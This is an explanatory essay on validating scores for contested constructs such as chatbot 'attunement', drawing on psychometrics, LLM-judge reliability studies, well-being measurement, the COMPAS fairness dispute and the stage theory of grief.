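# Validating measures of desirable AI behaviour when the underlying theory is contested

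## What does it mean to measure a desirable behaviour?

Validating a score means checking whether it measures the quality it is named after. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the central idea, construct validity, in 1955 for tests of people. Developers of AI models now face the same problem, because they publish scores for qualities such as honesty and empathy, which nobody can measure directly. The problem is worst for qualities that have no agreed theory, such as attunement (roughly, responding fittingly to a particular person's emotional state) and coherence (roughly, having values, preferences or conduct that fit together across cases). Researchers define both in several ways, and people disagree about how far an AI model ought to have them. A measure can still become popular without an agreed theory, just as the stage theory of grief became a standard before researchers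 tested it.

### From a word to a number

Suppose a small company runs a chatbot that people write to after breakups, bereavements and bad weeks at work. The team wants to know whether the chatbot is attuned.

Attunement is a *construct*, an attribute that we can't observe directly and must infer from behaviour. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) compares constructs with height. Measuring height takes some decisions, such as whether people keep their shoes on and whether to use standing height for someone who uses a wheelchair, but we can measure it directly with a ruler. We have to infer socioeconomic status from incomes, qualifications and job titles, which requires an argument about how they relate to status.

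So the team has to decide what it means by "attunement". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this as a separate step. It starts from the "background concept", everything people mean by attunement, and ends with a "systematized concept", an explicit definition tied to things someone could observe. The team decides that a reply is attuned if it shows an accurate grasp of what this person feels and responds in a way that suits that feeling. This definition covers only single replies, so a chatbot that starts well but loses track of the conversation after ten messages would pass. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to skip this step and go straight from a loose concept to a test, which hides the choice of definition in technical detail that outsiders can hardly challenge.

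The next step is *operationalisation*, which means choosing the tasks, rubric and scoring rule that turn the construct into a number. The team writes 200 scenarios, each a message from an invented user in some distress, and collects the chatbot's reply to each. It writes a rubric with three criteria (the reply recognises the emotion, is warm, and addresses the person's situation). An *LLM judge*, a second language model, reads the message, the reply and the rubric, weighs the criteria equally and gives a whole number from 1 to 7. Human raters could do this job, but they are slow and expensive. The team averages the 200 scores and publishes the result as "Attunement: 4.4 out of 7".

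Each of those choices could have been made differently, and a choice that looks reasonable can do harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from American healthcare, where hospitals used software to find the patients who most needed extra care. The software used each patient's predicted future costs as a stand-in for need. But people with poor access to care have lower costs for the same illness. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, a far smaller share than Black patients' health warranted.

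### Does the score hold still?

*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result when it is repeated or when another rater does the scoring. The team can run its judge again on the same replies (test–retest reliability), or compare the judge's scores with those of a second judge or a person (inter-rater reliability).

Raw agreement flatters raters, because some agreement comes free. Say the team simplifies the scores to "attuned" and "not attuned", and both the judge and a human rater call 90% of replies attuned. If each handed out labels at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

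κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If chance agreement is 82%, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges and found a similar drop on real data. On one widely used set of comparisons, judges that matched the human verdict about 85% of the time had a kappa near 0.48. The correction for chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. With three evenly used labels, it would only lower 0.85 to about 0.78, and the raw figure also leaves out comparisons that people scored as ties.

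Rerunning the same judge is also the narrowest check, since it holds fixed both the judge model and the wording of its instructions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated ratings of language learners' written requests. Repeat runs with the same model and wording agreed at .91 to .94, but the reliability of a single rating was .74 when the choice of model and wording were counted as possible sources of error. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the logic and are not estimates for any actual judge.

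*Attunement: 4.4* is a mean over 200 replies, and a mean can be stable even when the individual scores are unreliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human raters with a panel of LLM judges on 300 samples of model behaviour. Agreement on single samples ranged from .51 for guardedness to .12 for deference (again, 1 is perfect), but it rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. Averages may therefore be good enough for ranking models, but they are little help in judging whether a particular reply was good.

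### Steady and wrong

Suppose the team takes six real messages, has the chatbot answer them, and asks the people who wrote the messages to rate how well each reply fitted. Two LLM judges score the same replies.

| Reply | Length in words | Judge A | Judge B | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 90 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 130 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 170 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
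| 6 | 220 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The judges' scores correlate at 0.98 with each other, which would normally count as excellent agreement, but at only 0.03 and 0.05 with the recipients' ratings. Both judges score longer replies higher (suppose that these are also the more effusive ones), so they agree because they share a bias. The averages, 4.4 for the two judges together and 4.2 for the recipients, are too close to reveal the problem. Recipients can misjudge attunement, and someone may like a reply that misreads them. Still, a score almost unrelated to their ratings needs an explanation before it is reported as a measure of attunement.

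The measure lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the named construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Messick identified two threats to construct validity. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), as the team's does by looking only at single replies. Scores can also vary reliably with something irrelevant to the construct, such as length (construct-irrelevant variance). Adding scenarios tends to average out random noise, but it does not remove a systematic preference for long replies.

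Real judges can be consistent and still be biased or agree poorly with human raters. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of any model, 0.992. But when it chose between two answers, it picked the one in a particular position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judge models scored 300 replies three times each. They gave identical scores all three times on 97.3% and 92.3% of the replies, yet their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely among themselves. Those judges were small and dated, and the replies came from a very weak model, so the study is better evidence that consistent judges can disagree with humans than that current judges do.

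The findings on length conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used eight recent models to judge answers to doctors' questions, and a doubling of length went with an extra 0.59 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Longer answers may be more complete, and the physicians' review that could have settled this was unfinished. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the effect of length more directly by padding a reply with elaboration that adds no new facts. Three of the judge models still leaned towards the padded version, while Claude leaned slightly against it. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length in any of their 21 judges, but they used a single format, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, and they warn against applying the result to other formats. A team that scores single replies from 1 to 7 would therefore have to run the padding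 test itself.

Agreement with human raters wouldn't show that the judge is unbiased either. Kishore built a reward for length into the simulated scores, and they still correlated at .88 with the human ratings, above the usual benchmark of .70. None of the reliability or agreement checks detected the bias, which appeared only when the analysis tested specifically for length.

### Kinds of evidence

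Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test, and this is now the orthodox view in testing. The team's score of 4.4 might be a fair measure of how warm the chatbot sounds but a bad measure of attunement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) includes a short primer that describes the interpretation as a chain of inferences: from a performance to a score, from that score to performance on similar tasks, then to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. The team's chain starts with a judge's reading of one reply and ends with a product launch. Several kinds of evidence can support or weaken these inferences.

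*Content* evidence concerns coverage. If all 200 scenarios feature sad people who say they are sad, the test omits people who are angry or who joke to hide how they feel, and those may be the cases where attunement matters. *Structural* evidence concerns how the parts of the measure combine. The team's rubric weights its criteria equally, so a very warm reply based on a misreading of the person can score the same as a moderately warm one based on an accurate reading. If attunement requires understanding, this scoring rule contradicts the team's own definition.

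*Convergent* evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, such as ratings by experienced counsellors who have never seen the rubric. The other measure must also be sound. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two scores for the risk of reoffending will probably agree if both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and their agreement will hide the flaw they share.

The complement is *discriminant* evidence, which shows that the score correlates only weakly with measures of different things, such as length, politeness or general warmth. This may be the most informative kind of evidence for attunement. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that people rated replies from three language models at 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy on average, and replies written by humans at 3.71. But the models' replies were templatic, as the title says, and a template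 that would suit almost anyone is weak evidence of understanding this particular person. The team could test its judge by shuffling the replies so that each one answers somebody else's message. If the scores barely change, the judge is not measuring how well a reply fits the message. Ansari and colleagues cite a roughly similar experiment in medicine, in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

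*Criterion* evidence shows that the score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test, such as whether users report a day later that they felt understood. Researchers also need to justify their choice of outcome. Return visits, for example, would be easy to count, but users might come back because the chatbot helped them or because they had grown dependent on it.

Evidence about *consequences* concerns what happens once people act on the score. If the company trains its chatbot to raise its score of 4.4, and the judge gives longer replies higher scores, users will get longer replies. Jacobs and Wallach describe American schools where scores for teacher effectiveness, computed from pupils' test results, encouraged teachers to teach to the test. According to Messick, a bad consequence counts against validity only when it stems from a flaw in the measurement, and an accurate score can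 also have unwelcome effects.

Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is a matter of degree, so validation does not certify a measure as simply valid. Messick allows that a good validity argument can do without one kind of evidence if the others are strong enough.

### Where the answer key runs out

A test of equation-solving needs validation too, but it has the advantage that its answer key doesn't depend on the examiner's values. The solution of 3x + 5 = 20 is 5, whoever sets the test. No such key exists for replies to the message "Dad died on Tuesday and I have a presentation tomorrow." One reader wants the reply to focus on the death, another wants it to help the user get out of the presentation, and a third wants the chatbot to ask which the user would prefer. The team can write a key for this message, but the key will reflect the team's own view of what a good reply is.

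That makes attunement a *normative construct*, one whose definition includes a judgement about what is good or fitting. Philosophers have a related idea, "thick" concepts such as *kind*, *tactful* or *cruel*, which both describe and evaluate, unlike "thin" concepts such as *good*, which describe almost nothing. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova calls scientific statements that use thick concepts "mixed claims". One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being", which reads as an ordinary empirical finding but depends on how well-being is measured. Some psychologists take well-being to be a favourable balance of emotions, others satisfaction with one's life, and others good functioning, and each group has its own measure. Choosing a measure therefore means taking a side on what is good for people. "The new model is more attuned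 than the old one" is also a mixed claim.

Measuring desirable behaviour differs from measuring capabilities in degree, since definitions of capabilities are disputed too. Wallach and colleagues note that educators dispute what mathematical reasoning is, and that benchmarks for it start from different definitions, some closer to solving set problems and others to contributing to research. But people who disagree about the definition will still agree on the correct answer to each problem.

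### What the team is arguing about

Four people on the team dislike the published score. Anna thinks attunement means reflecting the user's feelings back, while Ben thinks it means working out what the user needs, which may be quite different. Chloe accepts the definition but doubts that a chatbot should be attuned at all, since lonely people may come to prefer it to their friends. Dev accepts both the definition and the aim but distrusts the LLM judge.

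Anna and Ben disagree over what the quality is, Chloe disagrees with the others over whether it is good, and Dev's complaint is about how to measure it. Padding tests and counsellors' ratings can settle only Dev's complaint. Evidence on loneliness would help with Chloe's disagreement, though she and a colleague could accept the same evidence and still weigh comfort against dependence differently. A better judge can't help Anna and Ben until they say which of the two things it should score. A construct is *contested* when competent users of the word for it disagree, as Anna and Ben do, over what it is.

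A disagreement about what a concept means can look like a disagreement about how to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups. Researchers then proved that no such program can be fair in both senses if the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute was about what fairness is, although it seemed to be about formulas.

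The team might at least be able to measure attunement without judging whether it is good. The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could generally make this kind of separation. In Alexandrova's account, he distinguished appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging things by it, from estimating, which means judging how far something shows the features of an ideal that one need not share. On this view, Chloe could estimate attunement. Ordinary usage gives the view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* discusses the word *lewd*. Someone can agree that an act is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with that.

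The same entry sets out an opposing argument by John McDowell. He thinks nobody could learn from a description alone exactly which cases a thick concept covers, including new ones, without seeing the point of the evaluation. If he is right, a thick concept is more than a description with an attitude attached. Philosophers still dispute this, but a rubric is an attempt at such a description, and the team can test its own by giving new messages and replies to people who know only the rubric and checking whether their verdicts match those of people who understand what attunement is for. Anna and Ben would first have to agree on who belongs in the second group.

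## What makes a measure valid when its theory is disputed?

Under the usual definition of validity, scores are valid to the extent that theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of them for a proposed use. Three American associations in education and psychology publish this definition in their joint standards for testing, and *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) describes it as a consensus. It doesn't help Anna and Ben much, because it takes a theory for granted and each of them has their own. Whether either of them can validate the score depends on what validation requires, and researchers disagree about that.

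### A web of predictions

Some tests can be checked against the outcome they are meant to predict. An employer who gives applicants a puzzle with blocks can check later whether the people who did well at the puzzle also do well at the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests that have no such outcome to check against. Many personality tests are like this, since a psychiatrist's rating of a patient may be no more accurate than the test. Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking these tests against everything else psychologists believe about the trait, or construct, being measured. They called these beliefs a *nomological network*, a set of laws, often rough and statistical, that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe.

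In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Later findings show that the scores also correlate at .45 with ratings of the students' tenseness by their fraternity brothers, at .55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, although they should if the test measured ambition, so anxiety is now the better explanation.

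All of this relies on the network, because we need a theory of anxiety to predict the correlations. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a bad one. The test is the most likely problem when the theory is well confirmed, but when the theory is weak, a developer can always blame the theory and keep the test. Cronbach and Meehl say that "this way lies delusion" unless the developer then works with a better theory, and they want new data for any theory altered to fit a disappointing result. A weak network therefore tests a measure poorly, because it yields few predictions and we can conclude little when one of them fails.

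A measure can be useful before its theory is finished. People first judged temperature by touch. Columns of mercury roughly agreed with touch but gave steadier results, and eventually physicists worked out why mercury expands. By then people trusted the thermometer more than touch. Intelligence tests have a similar history, since psychologists first valued them for agreeing with teachers' judgments and later trusted them over those judgments.

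When a theory is disputed rather than vague, people can draw opposite conclusions about a measure from the same evidence. Suppose researcher A uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on other people, while researcher B also includes repressed hostility. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it doesn't. They conclude that public validation is impossible unless the people who use a construct accept substantially the same network of laws linking it to other constructs and to observations. Anyone who rejects the test developer's theory has to validate the test for themselves.

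A dispute about theory can also change estimates of a test's validity. Cronbach and Meehl show how to roughly bound the share of a test's reliable variance that comes from the construct. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least .40² = 16% of the variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, .60² = 36% is a tentative lower limit for the relevant share, which therefore lies between 36% and 84%. Someone who thinks creativity draws on knowledge would not deduct the 16%, so they would have no basis for the upper limit.

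Few psychologists have done this much even where the theory is undisputed. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that researchers use the term "construct validity" widely but seldom quantify it with a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Meaning, use and existence

Messick thought that validation had to cover values as well as predictions, partly because the names of constructs imply value judgments. Calling a score "competence" or "creativity" praises people who score high, and the measure may not justify the praise. He recommended looking at a score from several value positions and using each to develop rival explanations that researchers can test.

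Messick also admitted that people often disagree about which influences on a score are irrelevant. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might count as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what should be measured in a test of "mathematical power", which American mathematics teachers defined more broadly. Whether warmth contaminates a test of attunement likewise depends on how attunement is defined. Messick's approach would have Anna and Ben state their disagreement openly, as his critics would say they should, but it gives them no rule for resolving it.

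In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns: how well evidence supports the meaning of a score and how well it supports a use. Chloe, for example, accepts the team's definition but doubts that a chatbot should be attuned. If the team confuses the two concerns, it might reject an accurate score because it dislikes the product, or keep an inaccurate one because users seem happy.

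*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) puts more weight on how scores are used. In Kane's approach, developers write out every inference and assumption that leads from the responses to the stated use, then judge whether the argument is complete and coherent and whether each step is plausible. Kane does not count an interpretation as valid if it is poorly defined or depends on doubtful inferences. How much theory developers need therefore depends on how much they claim. They need very little to claim that a judge gives higher scores to replies that name the user's emotion.

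The weakness is that an argument can look complete to its writers when it isn't. Messick makes this point about one of Kane's examples, a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions behind it, but none concerned adding up the marks, which lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. If Anna alone writes the argument for the attunement score, it probably won't include Ben's objection.

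Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. The three researchers think it is a mistake to focus so much on meaning and correlation, and that validation research should examine how the attribute produces the scores and put less effort into how it relates to other attributes.

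This definition is attractive when theories are disputed, because whether an attribute exists and affects a score doesn't depend on whether experts agree about it. A measure could therefore be valid while they disagree, or invalid although everyone accepts it. But researchers may be unable to establish whether a measure is valid in this sense. It is also unclear what it would mean for a normative attribute to cause anything. Perhaps only ordinary features of a reply, such as whether it identifies the right emotion, affect the score, and "fittingness" itself does not. Anna and Ben would then have to say which features they mean. Researchers can at least test statistically whether a set of scores behaves as if a single attribute produced them.

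### Two measures that both pass

Psychologists have been measuring well-being for decades without agreeing on what it is, which makes it a good place to see how validation works in a dispute. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, set out the reasoning that they think researchers follow in practice. They call it the "Implicit Logic". Researchers validate a measure M of a construct C to the extent that M respects three sources of evidence:

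1. A plausible theory of C inspired M.
2. People's answers to the questionnaire show that M tracks C.
3. Other knowledge about C is consistent with how M varies across contexts.

Their main example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, five items on which people judge how their life is going. The psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published it in 1985. For the second condition, Diener's team used factor analysis, a method for explaining the correlations between answers by a few underlying dimensions, and found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variance. For the third, they showed that the scores agreed closely with other measures of how people judge their lives and less closely with measures of mood or self-esteem. They also compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from a long interview about how active they had remained and how inclined they were to direct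 their own learning. The correlation was 0.43, which Alexandrova and Haybron call adequate by the standards of the discipline.

That evidence is weaker than it may sound. Finding a single factor shows that the five answers rise and fall together, but they would also do so if they all depended on the respondent's mood. A correlation of 0.43 means that the scores and the interview ratings share about 18% of their variance. The interviews were about activity and learning, and many dissatisfied people stay active and keep learning.

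Alexandrova and Haybron compare this logic with the history of temperature, in which scientists corrected the concept and the instruments against each other. They don't object to the logic, but they think the third condition rules out too little. Almost everything in this field correlates with almost everything else, and folk wisdom includes both the claim that money buys happiness and the claim that it doesn't. So they imagine two measures, A and B, that both correlate substantially with money, relationships, health and so on. A indicates that relationships matter more to well-being than money, and B indicates the reverse. Researchers could find both sets of correlations plausible and pass both measures, though one of them may be wrong.

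The same thing could happen to the chatbot team. Suppose Anna writes a rubric that rewards reflecting the user's feelings, Ben writes one that rewards working out what the user needs, and the team gets these (invented) correlations:

| Compared with | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| User felt understood | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| User's problem had eased a week later | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Counsellors' overall rating | 0.40 | 0.40 |
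| Length of reply | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both scores agree moderately with the counsellors, don't depend on length, and predict something valuable. To choose between them, the team must decide whether the first row matters more than the second, which is roughly what Anna and Ben originally disagreed about.

Some well-being researchers prefer questions about how people evaluate their lives to questions about their feelings, because the answers track income, governance and freedom more closely. Alexandrova and Haybron ask why a better measure should do that. If well-being consists of pleasant experience, as hedonists believe, it may not be very sensitive to such circumstances. In a global survey that Diener and colleagues analysed, life evaluations tracked material prosperity more closely, but feelings tracked whether people had been treated with respect, had friends to count on or had learned something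 new. One could reasonably think that these last are what a measure of well-being should pick up.

They call this avoidance of theory, and find a second form of it in how researchers choose questions. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS, includes items such as feeling alert, attentive, proud and determined, but none for joy, sadness, anxiety or peace of mind. Its developers began with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to cut it down until a longer list would have given much the same results. This is a sensible way to shorten a questionnaire, but it does not show that feeling attentive matters more to a good life than feeling joyful.

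Alexandrova and Haybron concede that they illustrate the problem without documenting how common it is, though both their examples are very popular scales. They propose a fourth condition, *normative validity*, which requires that a measure reflect what is important about the construct. At a minimum, validation papers should discuss this condition briefly, and it should count against a measure if what it measures isn't important on any theory of well-being. This minimum is easy to apply and would catch some bad measures, but it wouldn't help us choose between Anna's score and Ben's, because a respectable theory supports each.

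### Can data correct an idea of what is good?

One way to make a dispute manageable is to narrow the theory's scope. Alexandrova develops this idea in a later book, and *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum, 2023) summarises it. Philosophers usually offer high-level theories, such as hedonism, of what makes any human life go well. A *mid-level theory* covers only a particular kind of person, such as children or cancer patients. It can borrow from several high-level theories, and it must be specific enough to turn into a measurement procedure.

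The chatbot team could try the same thing. Anna and Ben might agree that attunement mostly means reflecting feelings when someone is newly bereaved, and mostly means seeing what the person needs when someone is panicking about a deadline. That would be progress, although some users would belong to both groups, such as someone whose father died on Tuesday and who has a presentation tomorrow.

Alexandrova also uses construct validation to answer sceptics who doubt that questionnaires can measure well-being at all. Lange and Grünbaum think her answer works against only some of them. They argue that validation tests a scale and the theory behind it together, so a good result can raise our confidence in the theory only if a bad one could have led us to revise it. Many moral philosophers, however, think that we find out what well-being is through reflection, thought experiments and counterexamples,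 and that no survey could show them wrong. Lange and Grünbaum call this view *methodological non-naturalism*. They quote the philosopher Fred Feldman, who holds that a questionnaire about satisfaction with various parts of life would measure the wrong thing even if psychologists fixed all its flaws, so strong correlations would not answer his objection.

They consider the obvious reply to the sceptic, which is that data can revise mid-level theories but not high-level ones. A convinced hedonist would still say that the right theory of well-being for cancer patients is whichever one follows from hedonism, regardless of the correlations in the data. Someone who draws on several high-level theories could also insist on choosing the mid-level one by reflection. The reply therefore assumes that data can revise mid-level theories, which the sceptic denies.

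I don't think one can fault that argument as a reply to Feldman. Their illustration makes his position look stronger, if anything. They imagine one theory on which students' well-being consists of developing their talents, and another on which it consists of having more pleasant than unpleasant states of mind. If the second theory's scale correlates better with life satisfaction, income and social life, construct validation favours the second theory. But a defender of the first can reply that developing a talent often leaves people with less money and less time with friends. The correlations count against her theory only if she already accepts that well-being should go with income and company, and Alexandrova and Haybron's A and B show how much that assumption leaves open.

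Validation is still useful to people whose values are fixed. A hedonist can use it to find out whether her questionnaire measures pleasure or just a habit of giving cheerful answers. Lange and Grünbaum accept this, and say that validation can help non-naturalists only to measure what they already take well-being to be. They suggest that such measures could not then justifiably inform policy, which seems too strong. A government could report that a policy raised well-being as hedonists understand it and lowered it as others understand it, and voters could use both facts.

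People's definitions also depend on evidence more than the contrast suggests. Anna may think attunement means reflecting feelings because she believes this makes people feel understood. If so, the team can test that prediction. If she would keep her definition even after learning that users find reflection irritating, the data can't change her mind. The team can find out which is true by asking her before the study what result would change her mind.

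### Disputes that a better metric cannot end

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term *essentially contested* for concepts that seem to attract endless disputes of this kind. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. People use such concepts to praise something as an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as an example of it. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie thought that these disputes could be genuine, with good reasons on every side, even though argument was unlikely to settle them.

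Jacobs and Wallach apply the idea to fairness in computer systems. Their best-known case is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Its critics and makers used different tests of fairness, and an invented example shows why better statistics could not reconcile the two sides. In each of two groups of 100 defendants, the program flags 60% of those who go on to reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend.

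| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, which is what the makers of COMPAS cared about. But among people who would never have reoffended, those in group 1 are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group 2, which was the critics' complaint. A more accurate program could narrow this gap, but as long as flags are equally reliable in both groups and catch the same share of reoffenders, the gap would close only if the program never flagged anyone wrongly. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that choosing a metric here means choosing which values to uphold, and that the mathematics hides this choice from the people it affects most.

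A new definition can also move the dispute to another concept without ending it. Some researchers define fairness as treating similar people similarly, which requires a measure of how similar two people are. Jacobs and Wallach point out that similarity is itself contested. Some arguments about COMPAS, though, are about measurement rather than values. People with opposite ideas of fairness could work together to find out whether arrests are a good stand-in for crimes.

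Some traditions in the social sciences require agreement on a single understanding of a contested construct before a measure of it can be valid. Others only require researchers to state which understanding they are measuring. Jacobs and Wallach prefer the weaker requirement because we often want to measure contested things anyway. This seems right for research, where readers can compare scores based on different definitions, but less suitable for a court or a company, which has to act on one of those scores.

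Attunement may not be contested in Gallie's sense, since Anna and Ben could be using one word for two things. They can check by dropping the word and publishing one score for "reflection" and another for "meeting needs". If they then have nothing left to argue about, the dispute was only about the word. If they still disagree about which score the chatbot should be trained to raise, they disagree about what is good for users, and someone has to decide whose view should count.

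### What an attunement score would need

To satisfy Cronbach and Meehl, Anna and Ben would each have to write down, before seeing the data, what their own idea of attunement predicts. Each could then validate a score for people who share that idea. They would also have to rule out a mistake that Cronbach and Meehl describe in early tests of empathy, in which a judge observed someone briefly and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on attitudes the judge brought to everybody, so they were not evidence that the judge could read a particular person. A judge who knew how people generally answer could have done well without noticing anything about the person being observed. A chatbot that sends everyone the same sympathetic template might do well on the team's test for a similar reason.

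Testing Borsboom and colleagues' condition requires an experiment. Two users each write that their father has died. One is devastated, and the other is relieved because the father was cruel. The team swaps the chatbot's replies and has the judge score them again. The replies are as long and as warm as before and still about a father's death, so if the scores fall, the most likely reason is that the replies no longer fit the users' feelings. Shuffling replies among all 200 messages is a cruder check, since a judge could pass it by detecting that a reply about a breakup doesn't answer a message about a death. Ben would want a second experiment, with two users who feel the same but need different things. If the scores fall in both experiments, the judge responds to what Anna means and to what Ben means, and a single number can't show how much of each a chatbot has.

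Messick would have the team ask what approval the word "attunement" implies and whether the scores justify it. He would also want the team to investigate Chloe's worry about lonely users, although if the score is accurate, her worry is an objection to the product and not to the measurement. Alexandrova and Haybron's fourth condition would require the team to write a paragraph on why what it scores matters to the user. The team might struggle to write one for its current rubric, because a warm reply that misreads the user can still score well.

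Under Kane's approach, the team has the easier option of claiming less. Instead of reporting "Attunement: 4.4 out of 7", it could report how often the chatbot correctly identifies the emotion in a message, as judged by the person who wrote it. Anna and Ben could both accept that figure, and defending it would require far less theory. It would not show that the chatbot is attuned, so the marketing department could not use that word.

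## What did the stage theory of grief claim, and what did the tests find?

The stage theory of grief holds that bereaved people pass through a set sequence of reactions, usually denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Unlike Anna's and Ben's ideas of attunement, which are too vague to predict much, this theory makes several testable predictions. Almost everyone who loses someone close should go through a period of distress, one reaction should dominate at a time, acceptance should be rare at first, and each person should have the reactions in the same order. Researchers have tested the first prediction quite thoroughly, but they have done much weaker tests of the order, which is what makes this a theory of stages.

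### Children, widows and dying patients

Researchers first described a sequence of this kind in children. The psychiatrist Parkes (2010) recalls in *Grief* that James Robertson and John Bowlby had watched young children living apart from their mothers. The children cried a great deal at first, then fell into despair, and eventually recovered and reached out to other people. Parkes joined Bowlby's unit in London in 1962 and found much the same in young widows, except that many described numbness before the crying began. His study, *The First Year of Bereavement*, followed 22 widows under 65, with at least five interviews each over 13 months.

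Bowlby's version for the bereaved had four phases: numbness, yearning and searching, disorganisation and despair, and reorganisation. His explanation, as Wortman and Boerner describe it in *Beyond the Myths of Coping with Loss*, was that crying and angry protest normally serve to reunite people who are attached to each other, and that the bereaved person cries and protests even though a reunion is impossible. The sample of twenty-two widows was small, but interviewing the same people repeatedly is the right way to look for a sequence. Parkes says that he and Bowlby recognised from the start that people didn't all go through the phases in the same way or at the same speed.

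Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, a psychiatrist in Chicago, began a seminar with dying patients in 1965 and published *On Death and Dying* in 1969. Parkes, who had met her on a visit to Chicago, says that she adapted the phases of grief to dying. The foundation that promotes her work says the stages came from what she heard from her patients. Either way, her evidence came from clinical interviews. She had no standard measure of the reactions and no count of how many patients went through all five stages in order.

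Her book was more complicated than the five stages it is known for. The EKR Foundation's *5 Stages of Grief* points out that it contains a chart of ten overlapping bands, including shock, "preparatory grief" and hope, and that only five of the bands are numbered. But the foundation also reports that a newspaper series under her name had set out five numbered stages three months before the book appeared, so the five-stage version was also hers.

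Kübler-Ross gradually extended her five stages from the dying to the bereaved. In 1969 she described patients' families having many of the same reactions. In 1974 she wrote that all her patients who became blind had gone through the same stages, and that anyone who loses something very important does too. *On Grief and Grieving*, which she wrote with David Kessler, applied the stages to mourners in 2005. This extension needed its own evidence because the two situations differ. A dying patient can bargain for more time, but it is harder to see what a widow could bargain for. Yearning, which is central to Bowlby and Parkes's account of grief, isn't one of Kübler-Ross's five stages.

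### People who never showed the expected distress

The psychologists Wortman and Silver (1989) made an early challenge to the assumptions behind the stages, more than to their sequence. In *The Myths of Coping With Loss*, they reviewed the evidence for the common belief among clinicians that people who suffer a serious loss must become very distressed, must "work through" the loss, and will then recover. In one study of 109 widows and widowers, only 35% were definitely or probably depressed a month after the death.

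A defender of the theory could reply that mourners who showed no distress were in denial, as some clinicians did say of people who seemed untroubled by a new disability. That reply is too convenient because denial is one of the stages, so mourners would support the theory whether or not they showed distress. Cronbach and Meehl worried about people rescuing theories in this way.

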